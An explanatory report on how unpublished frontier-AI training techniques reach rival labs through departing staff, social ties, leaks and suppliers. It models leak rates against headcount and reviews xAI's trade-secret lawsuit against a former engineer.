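# How unpublished AI training techniques spread between frontier labs through staff, social ties and suppliers

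## What do AI labs keep secret, and how can it reach a rival?

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the state of the art, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They all need computing power, data and methods. A rival with enough money can buy most of the first two. Methods are harder to buy because a lab's own researchers work them out by experiment, and the leading labs now publish far fewer of them than they once did. Even so, competitors often arrive at similar methods within months. Some methods spread through researchers who change employers, friends who discuss their work, staff who drop hints, and contractors who serve several labs at once. A rival can also discover a technique independently or work it out from a product on sale. It is uncertain how much each of these contributes, which matters for judging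 whether a lab could keep an important technique to itself if it tried.

### How labs make a frontier model

A language model is a large network of simple processing units, and its weights are numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. During training, software adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, and the finished model is in effect a very long file of these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several stages in building a model, and a lab can hold valuable secrets at any of them.

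Developers first collect text, images and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out what they do not want. This work can be very valuable. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, the small open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (weights), through pruning, deduplication and curation alone. Those methods may not explain the whole result, and the match is partial. In the chapter's comparison on a 2025 mathematics contest, OLMo 3 comes last with 78.1%, while every other model scores above 91%.

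In pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but little polish. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the American research organisation RAND, includes the "Chinchilla" result of 2022 as an example of a technique at this stage. The result concerned how to divide a fixed computing budget, and it moved developers towards smaller models trained on more data. A finding like this can be explained in one sentence and can change the plan for every large training run that follows.

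Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers may train it further on chosen examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs they want and penalizes it for outputs they do not. In one valuable technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward reflects people's preferences between answers. In another, the reward depends on something a computer can check, such as whether a sum is right or a program runs. Reinforcement learning also produced reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

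At deployment, engineers connect the model to a chat window, web access and filters, and serve it to customers. Techniques at this stage mostly save time and money. In speculative decoding, for instance, a small, fast model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, so the user waits less.

These examples are all public, because nobody outside a lab can cite techniques that are still secret, but they illustrate the kind of knowledge at stake. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. A rival that learns a better pretraining recipe still has to pay for a pretraining run, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Many post-training techniques are cheaper to try because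 the rival can apply them to a model it already has.

### What counts as an algorithmic insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insight" for a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, for example in performance, efficiency or ease of deployment. The term covers both the conceptual breakthrough and its practical implementation. It excludes computing power, raw datasets and model weights. It also excludes common knowledge in the field, such as backpropagation (the standard procedure for working out how to adjust the weights), unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation.

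How easily an insight gets out depends partly on its size, how many people need it, where it is stored and how much an outsider can tell from the product. A prompt format or a tuning trick may take a few sentences to explain, whereas a complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too many for anyone to memorize. A small team can keep some secrets, but many techniques are useless until engineers across the company apply them, and each extra person is another possible leak. An insight may exist in source code, a design document, a slide for management or a researcher's memory, and often in several of these at once, so restricting access to the code doesn't stop people from describing the insight to others. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace in the product, but the concept of a reasoning model was plain to anyone who used one.

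Two further properties mainly affect how much an insight is worth to whoever obtains it. Transferability is how well it carries over to other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays useful before something better replaces it or another lab finds it independently, which can range from weeks to years. Shelf life matters for any claim that "secrets always leak", because a technique that is obsolete after six months and leaks after a year stayed secret for as long as it had commercial value.

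Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how much information it takes to convey. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models. The mechanism is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. This judgement comes from a workshop and a set of famous cases, which may be unusually simple because simple ideas become famous. But even a few valuable secrets this compact would be a problem for a lab.

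The same study cites an estimate that the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. That is roughly a threefold gain each year in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If the estimate is right, a lab whose methods are eight months behind needs about twice as much computing power for the same result. But the estimate covers both published and unpublished methods, and labs published freely for much of that period, so it doesn't show how much secret methods alone are worth.

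### Techniques compared with weights

Labs also want to protect their model weights. These form a single enormous file, which a company can keep on guarded servers, whereas techniques are small and scattered. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of how AI might develop, estimates that a thief would have to move about 1 kilobyte of data a month to steal the secrets, and 2 terabytes a month to steal the weights. A kilobyte is a longish paragraph of plain text. Dean puts the ratio at "around a million times", but the two figures imply about two billion.

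The one-kilobyte figure is an assumption, not a measurement. Dean supposes that one could rank a lab's most useful information from the past month, and counts the loss of a tenth of the top 10 kilobytes as a successful theft. Real know-how can't be divided and ranked so neatly. But whatever the exact size of such secrets, employees can probably reproduce them from memory, which no one could do with a model's weights. Dean notes that this matters for poaching staff as well as for espionage.

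Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the same point about value in 2025, when he spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He gave no example, and he had a reason to stress how valuable and exposed the secrets were, because he was discussing Chinese industrial espionage and asking for more help from the American government. The figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate from someone in a position to know. His claim is at least plausible, since several of the most important published techniques take very little space to write down.

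Stolen weights and leaked insights also differ in what the recipient gains. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights can run the model immediately, without doing any research, whereas someone who learns an insight gets no model to run but can use the insight in every model they train from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider what would have happened if an outsider had obtained RLHF before it was published. The outsider would not have had a finished model, but could have made each generation of language models they trained far more usable. The recipient of an insight needs the chips, data and engineers to act on it. A small criminal group lacks these, but a rival frontier lab has all three, which makes it about the best-placed recipient.

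The two assets overlap, since access to a model's weights can reveal some of the methods used to train it. A developer can also train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation. This copies abilities without the technique that produced them, so a rival's model suddenly performing as well as the leader's does not prove that the leader's method has spread.

### The idea, the implementation and the know-how

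A technique includes at least an idea, an implementation and know-how, which spread at different speeds. In mixture-of-experts, for example, the idea is to build a network from many sub-networks and use only a few of them on any given piece of text. The implementation is the code that routes each piece of text to the right sub-networks and spreads the work over thousands of chips without leaving most of them idle. The know-how is what the team learned along the way, such as which settings made training unstable, which variants looked good on small models but failed on large ones, and when to stop a bad run. Much of this know-how is judgement, and nobody has written it all down.

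The idea spreads most easily because it scores badly on nearly all of RAND's measures. It is short enough to explain in conversation, and many people in the company have to know it, including some who never work on the code. Rivals can sometimes infer it from the product. They can also use it when their own software and chips are quite different, which is often not true of the code. Even learning only that an approach works helps a competitor choose which of many possible experiments to pay for.

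An implementation is usually larger than an idea and depends on the systems around it. Taking one usually means copying files, which leaves a trail. Amodei's few lines of code are an exception, because they are no larger than an idea. Know-how leaves no trail, but it is slow to pass on in conversation and mostly spreads when the person who has it changes labs. A rival with only the idea still has to work out the implementation and know-how. Two people can therefore disagree about whether "the technique" leaked in the same episode, because one means the idea and the other means everything needed to make it work.

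### Why the labs stopped publishing

None of this mattered much while the labs published their methods. When OpenAI was founded in 2015, it promised to encourage its researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that OpenAI publicly released the code and weights for GPT-1, its first language model. OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a smaller version.

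That paper has since become a cautionary tale about publishing. Google patented parts of the technology, but nobody paid Google for it, the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla says in a Chinese news article by 许 (2026), *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*. In the same article, Nur Ahmed, who studies AI at the University of Arkansas, says a drug company can publish a finding and still have a patent to protect it, while an AI company often gains very little from disclosure.

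Commercial pressure became acute after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022 and Google's investors began to worry that the company had lost its lead. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers to keep competitors from profiting from them. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now" (Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) repeats the *Financial Times* report and includes DeepMind's response that it remained committed to publishing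 research.

AI labs also appear to be disclosing less than they used to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time of several of their largest systems, Stanford HAI reports. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 and found an average of 40, down from 58 a year earlier. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the indicators and the set of companies both changed, and the index covers matters such as energy use and user policies that have little to do with training secrets. Meta is a clearer example. Its score dropped by 29 points, and it issued no technical report for its Llama 4 model, according to Stanford University (2025).

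The article by 许 also describes a 2026 preprint by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and his team, who looked for papers led by staff at 317 AI start-ups worth over a billion dollars each. More than half of the companies had no such papers. At OpenAI, which has some 4,500 employees, only eight people had led five or more. The team did not count blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now put much of what they disclose, so these numbers understate how much the companies make public.

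Academic AI research has become more open. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that in a sample of 56,800 conference papers, the share of empirical papers with good documentation rose from 8% in 2014 to 43% in 2024. But the study covers only published papers, and it raises the possibility that companies hold back the work closest to their products. Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what external evaluators of their models may publish, out of concern for trade secrets, according to Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

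### How a technique can reach a rival

When a second lab's model uses a technique, nothing in the model shows where the technique came from, and more than one route may have contributed. For example, a rumour might persuade a team to try a technique, but the team would still have to work out how to do it.

Four routes run through people:

- Researchers take jobs at a competitor and bring what they remember, a possibility that arises with moves such as that of Noam Shazeer, co-lead of Google's Gemini models, who left for OpenAI in June 2026.
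- Friends and former colleagues at different labs talk, and someone says more than their employer would like.
- Journalists publish leaks, rumours circulate and staff drop hints in public, any of which can tell a rival that a method exists and roughly what it is.
- Suppliers and contractors, such as firms that produce training data, work for several labs at once and see part of what each is doing.

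Three other explanations require no personal contact:

- A rival's researchers may invent the same technique independently, with no information from the first lab.
- They may infer it from the released product, by studying the model's behaviour, price or speed, or the announcement that came with it.
- Or they may simply read about it, once the first lab or anyone else who has found the technique publishes it.

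## How many people know a lab's techniques, and how fast has that number grown?

The number of people who know a technique matters because all four routes through people start with one of them. Frontier labs do not publish that number, but their headcounts have risen from hundreds to thousands since 2023. One forecaster estimates that one or two thousand people at the leading American lab can see a good part of its most useful recent findings. Whether a group that large can keep a secret depends on how often each member leaks, and reasonable guesses at that rate differ by a factor of about a thousand.

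### Headcounts since 2023

During 2023 OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February to 770, and Anthropic from 85 to 300, according to The Information, a technology news site. Cohere, a smaller developer of language models, grew from 150 to 275. By March 2026 OpenAI had about 4,500 employees. It planned to reach 8,000 within the year, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Semafor in *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026). Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the prospectus for its stock-market listing, cited in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

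From late 2023 to these latest counts, OpenAI's staff multiplied by about 2.1 each year and Anthropic's by about 2.8. OpenAI would keep almost exactly the same pace if it reached 8,000 staff by the end of 2026. At these rates, more than half of each company's staff have been there for less than a year.

Market-research firms such as RocketReach, PitchBook and LeadIQ sell estimates of company headcounts. They may build these from LinkedIn profiles, surveys and news stories, but they don't fully explain their methods. In autumn 2025 such estimates put OpenAI at about 7,400 people, far above the 4,500 that the press reported half a year later. OpenAI was hiring throughout, so the two figures can't both be correct counts of the same group. The higher one may include contractors, or former staff who never updated their profiles. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has cautioned against the higher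 numbers.

The two kinds of source agree more closely on growth than on headcount. In autumn 2025, press reports implied that OpenAI's staff was growing 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic's threefold, while the market-research figures implied twofold and 2.4-fold. Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident that both companies have roughly doubled or tripled their staff every year, but much less confident about how many people OpenAI employed on a given date.

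Other labs are harder to count. Google DeepMind had about 6,700 people in autumn 2025 and was growing 1.4-fold a year, according to market-research estimates, but half of the data points behind that trend come from a single source. There are too few figures on xAI, DeepSeek and Meta's AI division to work out a trend, but each was smaller than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the most recent estimates.

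### Researchers and everyone else

Many of the newer employees sell the product or help customers use it. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed the open roles at leading labs in early March 2026 for the research organisation Epoch AI. Sales and related jobs made up 31% of openings at Anthropic, up from 17% a year earlier, and 28% at OpenAI, up from 18%. Research made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

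In the same analysis, OpenAI had 21 openings connected with designing its own chips, which made up 3% of its listings, so it had about 700 listings in all. Around 50 would have been in research and nearly 200 in sales. If OpenAI hired its planned 3,500 extra people in those proportions, only about 250 of them would be researchers.

That last figure is a rough guide at best. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one listing may lead to one hire, ten hires or none, and that openings describe the staff a company wants rather than the staff it has. The research category is also too narrow for counting who knows the methods, because engineers who run the training clusters, make the finished model cheaper to serve or design chips for it need to know a good deal about how the model works. Still, total headcount has almost certainly grown faster than the number of people who know how to train a frontier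 model.

Google DeepMind needs few salespeople of its own because Google's existing sales organisation distributes the Gemini models. A headcount of 6,700 there may therefore include more people with technical knowledge than a larger headcount at OpenAI.

### Who can see the methods

Dean's security forecast estimates how many people know the methods themselves, and calls them privileged-access employees. An employee has privileged access if the lab authorises them to see more than a tenth (a few hundred words) of its 20 most useful kilobytes of information from the past 30 days. Dean sometimes uses 10 kilobytes instead, but the estimates are too rough for the difference to matter.

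By this definition, Dean puts the number at about 1,000 people at the leading American company in 2024 and 200 at its Chinese counterpart. The American figure rises to about 2,000 through 2026 and the Chinese one grows about fivefold, then both fall sharply. In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals an American model's weights in early 2027, the American government helps the leading lab tighten its security, and AI systems take over much of the research. The lab then needs far fewer insiders, and Dean projects that their number will fall to 200 and then to around 100 by the end of that year.

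All of these figures are estimates that Dean, a forecaster, published in April 2025 without supporting access records or a staff survey. The later cut also depends on events in a fictional scenario. The earlier figures look reasonable beside the headcounts. If OpenAI grew steadily after 2023, it had about 1,800 employees at the end of 2024, so 1,000 insiders would have been more than half the company. Two thousand would be a quarter of a company of 8,000, and the share should fall when so many of the new jobs are in sales. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also estimates that thousands of people have access, though only dozens need to know.

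Dean's figure counts people with privileged access, but they may not all know the same techniques. Nine employees could each have such access without having read any of the same material. A technique that one small team is still testing may be known to 20 people at a lab with 2,000 insiders, while a technique that affects every training run may be known to nearly all of them. The definition also covers only authorised access, so it excludes colleagues who hear about a result over lunch and people who have just resigned but still remember recent findings.

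### How long a group can keep a secret

A simple model relates the number of people who know a secret to how long it lasts. Suppose N people know the secret, and each independently leaks it at the same small rate of p times per year. The expected number of leaks over t years is then pNt. Because leaks are independent and occur at a steady rate, the chance that none occurs and the secret survives is e^(−pNt).

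As an illustration, p = 0.001 means one leak a year, on average, for every thousand people who know the secret. With 50 insiders, the secret has a 95% chance of lasting a year. That chance falls to 37% with 1,000 insiders and 14% with 2,000. The average wait for the first leak falls from 20 years to one year and then to six months.

Only the product of the three quantities matters, so doubling the number of people has the same effect as doubling the time. A technique that 1,000 people know and that loses its value after six months has a 61% chance of staying secret that long. Growth in the group lowers that chance. If the group starts the year at 1,000 people and doubles steadily over the next twelve months, it accumulates about 1,440 person-years of exposure instead of 1,000, and the technique's chance of staying secret for the year drops from 37% to 24%.

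Dean's forecast takes a different approach because it is about spies. It assumes that roughly 0.5% of the American company's employees with privileged access are leaking to the other side at any one time, willingly or under coercion, and that this share peaks at 1% in 2026. Dean notes that the starting figure roughly matches the proportion of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. At 1%, a group of 2,000 would contain about 20 leakers. A group of 200 would have only a 13% chance of containing none, and a group of 100 a 37% chance. This fits Dean's view that at least one would probably remain after the cut to 200. A rival company has no intelligence service and is unlikely to coerce anyone, so these percentages don't carry over to ordinary competition, but they show how small a group has to be before it is likely to contain no leakers.

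### Leak rates from exposed conspiracies

The value of 0.001 was only an illustration. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate the rate from real cases. The purpose was to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, by asking how long so many people could have kept quiet. Grimes used three secrets that insiders had exposed:

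- PRISM, an internet surveillance programme at the American National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden revealed after about six years. Grimes allowed for up to 30,000 people who knew.
- The Tuskegee experiment, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. It lasted 25 years after it became plainly unethical, and Grimes allowed for 6,700 people.
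- Unsound forensic work at the FBI, which came out six years after a scientist there began writing to his superiors about it. Here the figure was 500 people.

For each case, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out, and solved for p. The result was about 4 leaks per million people per year for both PRISM and Tuskegee, and 245 for the FBI. With these rates, exp(−pNt) gives the following chances that a secret survives for one year.

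| People who know | p = 0.001 (illustration) | p = 0.000245 (FBI) | p = 0.000004 (PRISM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 82% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 78% | 99.6% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 61% | 99.2% |

A lab with 2,000 insiders will probably lose its secret within a year at the illustrative rate, but will almost certainly keep it that long at the PRISM rate. In Grimes's paper, which people often cite to show that large conspiracies fail, the groups that fail quickly have hundreds of thousands of members. Grimes calculates that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5% risk of exposure.

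In the paper, Grimes replaces the simple equation's pN with 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance that at least one person leaks in a given year. The two are nearly equal when pN is small, but Grimes's expression can't rise above 1, so the chance that a secret survives one year never falls below 37%, however many people know it. This is why the paper gives similar lifetimes for two secrets with very different numbers of participants. Exposure becomes 95% likely after 3.7 years for a faked moon landing with 411,000 participants and after 3.2 years for a suppressed cancer cure with 714,000. For 2,000 people at p = 0.001, Grimes's version gives a 42% chance of surviving the year, compared with 14% in the simple version. The simple version seems better for large groups, because adding people should keep adding risk. A later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*,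 keeps the same expression but adds up the risk over time as the size of the group changes.

The fitted rates are a bigger problem than the equation. Grimes deliberately chose numbers that favour the conspirators, which lowers p. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the entire staff of the NSA, and Grimes accepts that far fewer would have known about the programme. If 1,000 knew, the same method gives a rate 30 times higher. In the FBI case, only 28 agents did the microscopic hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. Using 28 people instead of 500 raises the rate to about 0.0044 a year. At that rate, a secret shared by 1,000 people would have about a 1% chance of lasting a year, compared with 78% in the table. Grimes had reasons for using 500, since the whistle-blower's complaints went well beyond hair analysis, but the rate from a single case evidently depends heavily on how many people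 are counted.

The rates are also biased upwards, because all three secrets came out and secrets that never did can't be included. Grimes acknowledges this but thinks the cautious headcounts more than offset it, since even small conspiracies such as Watergate came to light quickly. That may be right, but three cases are too few to settle it.

Even a precise rate for government scandals might not apply to AI labs, where people have different reasons to talk. The philosophy paper *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses Charles Pigden's idea that a conspiracy is "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain a lot by betraying it. Snowden risked severe punishment. A researcher who mentions a training trick to a friend at another lab probably risks much less, may not think of it as a leak, and may hear something useful in return. On the other hand, Grimes's whistle-blowers were exposing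 conduct they thought was wrong, and few people feel a moral duty to reveal how a company tunes its reinforcement learning. Lab employees also often own shares in their employer, so they lose money if it falls behind. A lab could therefore have a low rate of public disclosure but a high rate of private disclosure, which is enough for a rival to learn its techniques.

### Where the simple model breaks down

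The formula assumes that every insider is equally likely to leak. If they aren't, it still works with the sum of their individual rates, but the differences matter a great deal when a lab restricts access. Suppose 2,000 people know a technique and leak at an average rate of 0.001 per person per year, which gives it a 14% chance of staying secret for a year. If the lab cuts the group to 200 typical members, the chance rises to 82%. But the people who keep access are likely to be the senior researchers who understand the technique best, know the most people at other labs and get the most job offers. If they accounted for half of the original risk, the chance rises only to 37%.

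People who lose access still remember what they knew. In Grimes's model of a one-off secret, the group shrinks only as its members die. A lab loses people much faster through ordinary staff turnover, and some of them go straight to a competitor. Grimes adds that removing conspirators quickly would probably cause panic and disunity, making each remaining member more likely to talk. Dean expects part of the cut in 2027 to come from firing people, so the months just after it could be riskier than one would expect from the new headcount. The risk from former insiders would then fade as their knowledge went out of date.

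Another simplification is to assume that any leak ends the secret. One credible whistle-blower can be enough to expose a scandal, but a leaked technique may reach someone who doesn't understand or believe it, or it may reach only one competitor. If only one leak in ten gives a rival something it can use, 2,000 people at p = 0.001 have an 82% chance of keeping the secret for a year, the same as 200 people if every leak counts. But partial leaks can also add up. One former employee may know that a method exists, another which version failed, and a third roughly how much computing power it took. A rival that hires all three may be able to reconstruct a technique that none of them could have explained alone.

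People also don't leak independently. Colleagues copy one another's habits, and a dispute with management can make many of them resent the company at once. If a lab is equally likely to have a culture in which nobody leaks and one in which each person leaks at a rate of 0.002 a year, the average rate is still 0.001, but a secret shared by 1,000 people has a 57% chance of lasting a year instead of 37%. The chance is higher because the leaks are concentrated in the half of cases where the culture is loose. The average therefore overstates the risk for a disciplined lab and understates it for a careless one, and a lab's culture could matter as much as its headcount.

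Finally, rivals may discover a technique on their own. Grimes counts only exposure by insiders, which is a serious omission for a lab whose competitors are running similar experiments and studying its products. If there is an even chance that a rival will work out a technique within a year without any leak, every one-year figure is halved. Cutting the number of insiders from 2,000 to 50, at p = 0.001, would then raise the chance that the lab alone still has the technique after a year from 7% to 48%. Even if no insider leaked it, the chance would be only 50%.

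## What does a researcher take to a rival lab, and what can the law stop?

Researchers who change labs take their memories, judgement and contacts with them, and a few have allegedly taken files as well. American courts can act quickly against someone who copies files, but they can do much less about what a person remembers. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, refuses to enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. xAI sued OpenAI over eight departing employees and lost in June 2026, before the case reached the stage of examining evidence.

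### Who has moved

In mid-2025 Meta hired a group of OpenAI researchers for a new superintelligence lab under Alexandr Wang. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, became the lab's chief scientist. Meta was reportedly offering pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in some cases billions, according to Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*. Meta also hired Andrew Tulloch from Thinking Machines Lab and Daniel Gross from Safe Superintelligence, both start-ups founded by former OpenAI leaders. Several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

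Thinking Machines has lost people to OpenAI too. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had hired about 20 OpenAI staff before she announced the company in February 2025. In January 2026 three members of the founding team, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI, and the press reported that a fourth researcher, Lia Guy, was following them. Lilian Weng, another co-founder, left in the summer of 2026. The Information reported that she was also rejoining OpenAI, to work on AI systems that help improve later ones. By then Zoph was leaving OpenAI for the second time.

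Google DeepMind's best-known losses came in June 2026, when Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, announced a move to OpenAI and, two days later, John Jumper announced a move to Anthropic. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to hire Shazeer and part of the team at Character.ai, a chatbot start-up, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*. Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, so his move may have little to do with secrets about training chatbots.

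These moves made the news, but the venture capital firm SignalFire has tracked hiring more systematically, using its own database of career histories without access to the labs' personnel records. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports the firm's 2025 results. Of the employees each company had hired over the previous two years, Anthropic had kept 80%, DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1.

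The ratios show which way more people moved but not how many, since eight to one could mean eight people or eighty. If they compare numbers of people, they also partly reflect company size, because OpenAI was larger and would have lost more people to Anthropic than it gained even if staff at both were equally inclined to switch.

The retention figures allow a rough estimate of how many people take methods to rivals. If the figures measure the share of recruits still at a lab two years after joining, 67% retention means about 18% leave each year, and 80% means about 11%. A lab with 2,000 people who can see its recent methods, which is Dean's estimate for the leading American company, would lose between 210 and 360 of them a year. Even if only one in ten joined a frontier competitor, that would be 20 to 40 people. At a rate of one leak per thousand insiders a year, the same lab would have only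 two leaks. Departures therefore look like a much bigger channel than deliberate leaking, provided that a typical mover passes on anything useful. The estimate also assumes that insiders leave as often as other staff, which may be wrong, because labs spend heavily to keep them. OpenAI reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million and extra equity of $20 million or more to stop people from joining Safe Superintelligence.

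### What a mover can carry

xAI's lawsuit contains an unusually concrete description of what one researcher might know. According to xAI, Xuechen Li, a senior engineer, prepared a slide deck for a job interview at OpenAI about his work on Grok 4, xAI's main model. xAI alleges that it covered the company's training recipes and checkpoints (saved copies of a model partway through training). Other slides allegedly described what causes problems in post-training, how different recipes had performed, which gave the best results, and what had gone wrong in xAI's own training. If xAI's description is right, a good part of several months' work on reinforcement learning fitted into about 14 slides.

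Much of that list concerns comparisons and failures, which can help a new employer almost at once. Suppose a lab has ten plausible ways to fix a problem, only one of which works. Testing them one at a time will take 5.5 tests on average. If a recruit can rule out six of the ten, the average falls to 2.5. That saves more than half of the computing time, even though the recruit hasn't revealed the answer and may not know it. But methods often fail for local reasons, such as a bug or too small a trial, and a recruit who confidently rules out the right answer could delay the new lab by months.

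A remembered recipe is also quick to use if the two labs train in similar ways. A researcher may remember the order of the training stages, the rough mix of data or the setting that stopped a run from collapsing. The new lab still has to check these on its own models, because a setting that suits one network may be wrong for another, but checking them takes much less work than finding them from scratch.

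Files are more complete than memory but often harder to use. A rival lab would have to rewrite much of the copied training code to fit its own systems, and a frontier lab already has working code. Documents with experimental results would probably be more useful, since no one can memorise all the results. Copying code or documents exposes both the researcher and the new employer to legal trouble.

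Axios notes that the most sought-after researchers also bring judgement about which ideas to pursue and experience of running enormous experiments. This judgement stays useful longer than any one technique, but applying it takes a lab's resources. Thinking Machines had plenty of experienced people and had raised about $2 billion, yet by January 2026 it had released only one product, a tool for fine-tuning open models, along with some research papers and blog posts. Kahn and Goldman suggest that such start-ups struggle to get enough chips, though a young company may also choose to do research before it sells anything. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, did become a frontier lab, and by mid-2025 its models beat OpenAI's and Google's on important software engineering benchmarks. But that took about four years, during which it built up its own computing power, code and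 staff. An established lab already has these, so a recruit who joins one can be useful much sooner.

Finally, researchers who change labs bring contacts. They know whom to ask when they get stuck, including friends at their old lab, and well-known researchers attract other recruits.

The size of the pay packages is an imperfect measure of the value of what researchers bring with them, because the offers have other purposes too. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that OpenAI may have seen the January hires as a chance to disrupt Thinking Machines' fundraising. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz also joined the part of OpenAI that builds products, and did not report to its head of research.

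No published study appears to measure how much unpublished technique researchers take with them to a rival lab. Measuring this would be hard because labs tend to recruit specialists in areas where they have already decided to invest, so their models would probably improve in those areas even if the recruits brought no secrets. Separating the effect of the secrets from that of the investment would require experiment logs from both labs, and neither has a reason to share them. Any claim that staff moves account for most of the spread of techniques, or for very little of it, is therefore inferred from the number of moves and from anecdotes.

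### What the law counts as taking a secret

American law protects information as a trade secret if it has value because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company misappropriates a trade secret if it acquires the secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it improperly. A company can also misappropriate a secret by disclosing or using it without the owner's consent, but not merely by possessing it.

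Trade secret law still protects a secret that an employee has memorised. But researchers are free to use their general skill and whatever is common knowledge in the field, and the line between these and a secret is unclear. "We tried that at my last lab and it didn't work" might reveal a result that was expensive to obtain, or it might be what any expert would have predicted.

Courts in many American states can step in before a departing employee has misused any secrets, under a doctrine called inevitable disclosure. A company invoking it argues that its former employee's new job is so similar to the old one that the employee can't help using the company's secrets. Sarah Tishler, a lawyer who represents companies in such disputes, explains in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* and related commentary that California's courts reject the doctrine. In *Whyte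 v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a California court reasoned that the doctrine would turn ordinary employment contracts into agreements not to compete, which the state does not allow. A lab in California therefore has to show that a rival did something wrong, not just that a leak is likely.

### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

xAI sued Li on 28 August 2025. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) contains four claims: breach of his confidentiality agreement, misappropriation of trade secrets, violation of a California law on access to computer data, and fraud. xAI alleges that he copied its entire code base. It also says that he quit three days after selling about $7 million of company shares, and that he later admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, to taking secrets and trying to cover his tracks, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025).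 These are xAI's allegations, and Li denies wrongdoing.

On 2 September, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California signed a temporary restraining order against Li (*Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, 2025). The order required him to give up his devices and online accounts for up to 14 days so that specialists could find and delete xAI's material. Until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of its confidential information, he could not have any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor, or discuss generative AI with a competitor's employees, suppliers or customers.

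In practice this was a short noncompete in a state that doesn't enforce them, and evidence of copied files made it possible. Lin also forbade Li to use or disclose xAI's confidential information, which presumably includes whatever he remembered. But the condition for returning to work covered only what he could delete, because forensic specialists can check a laptop but not a person's memory.

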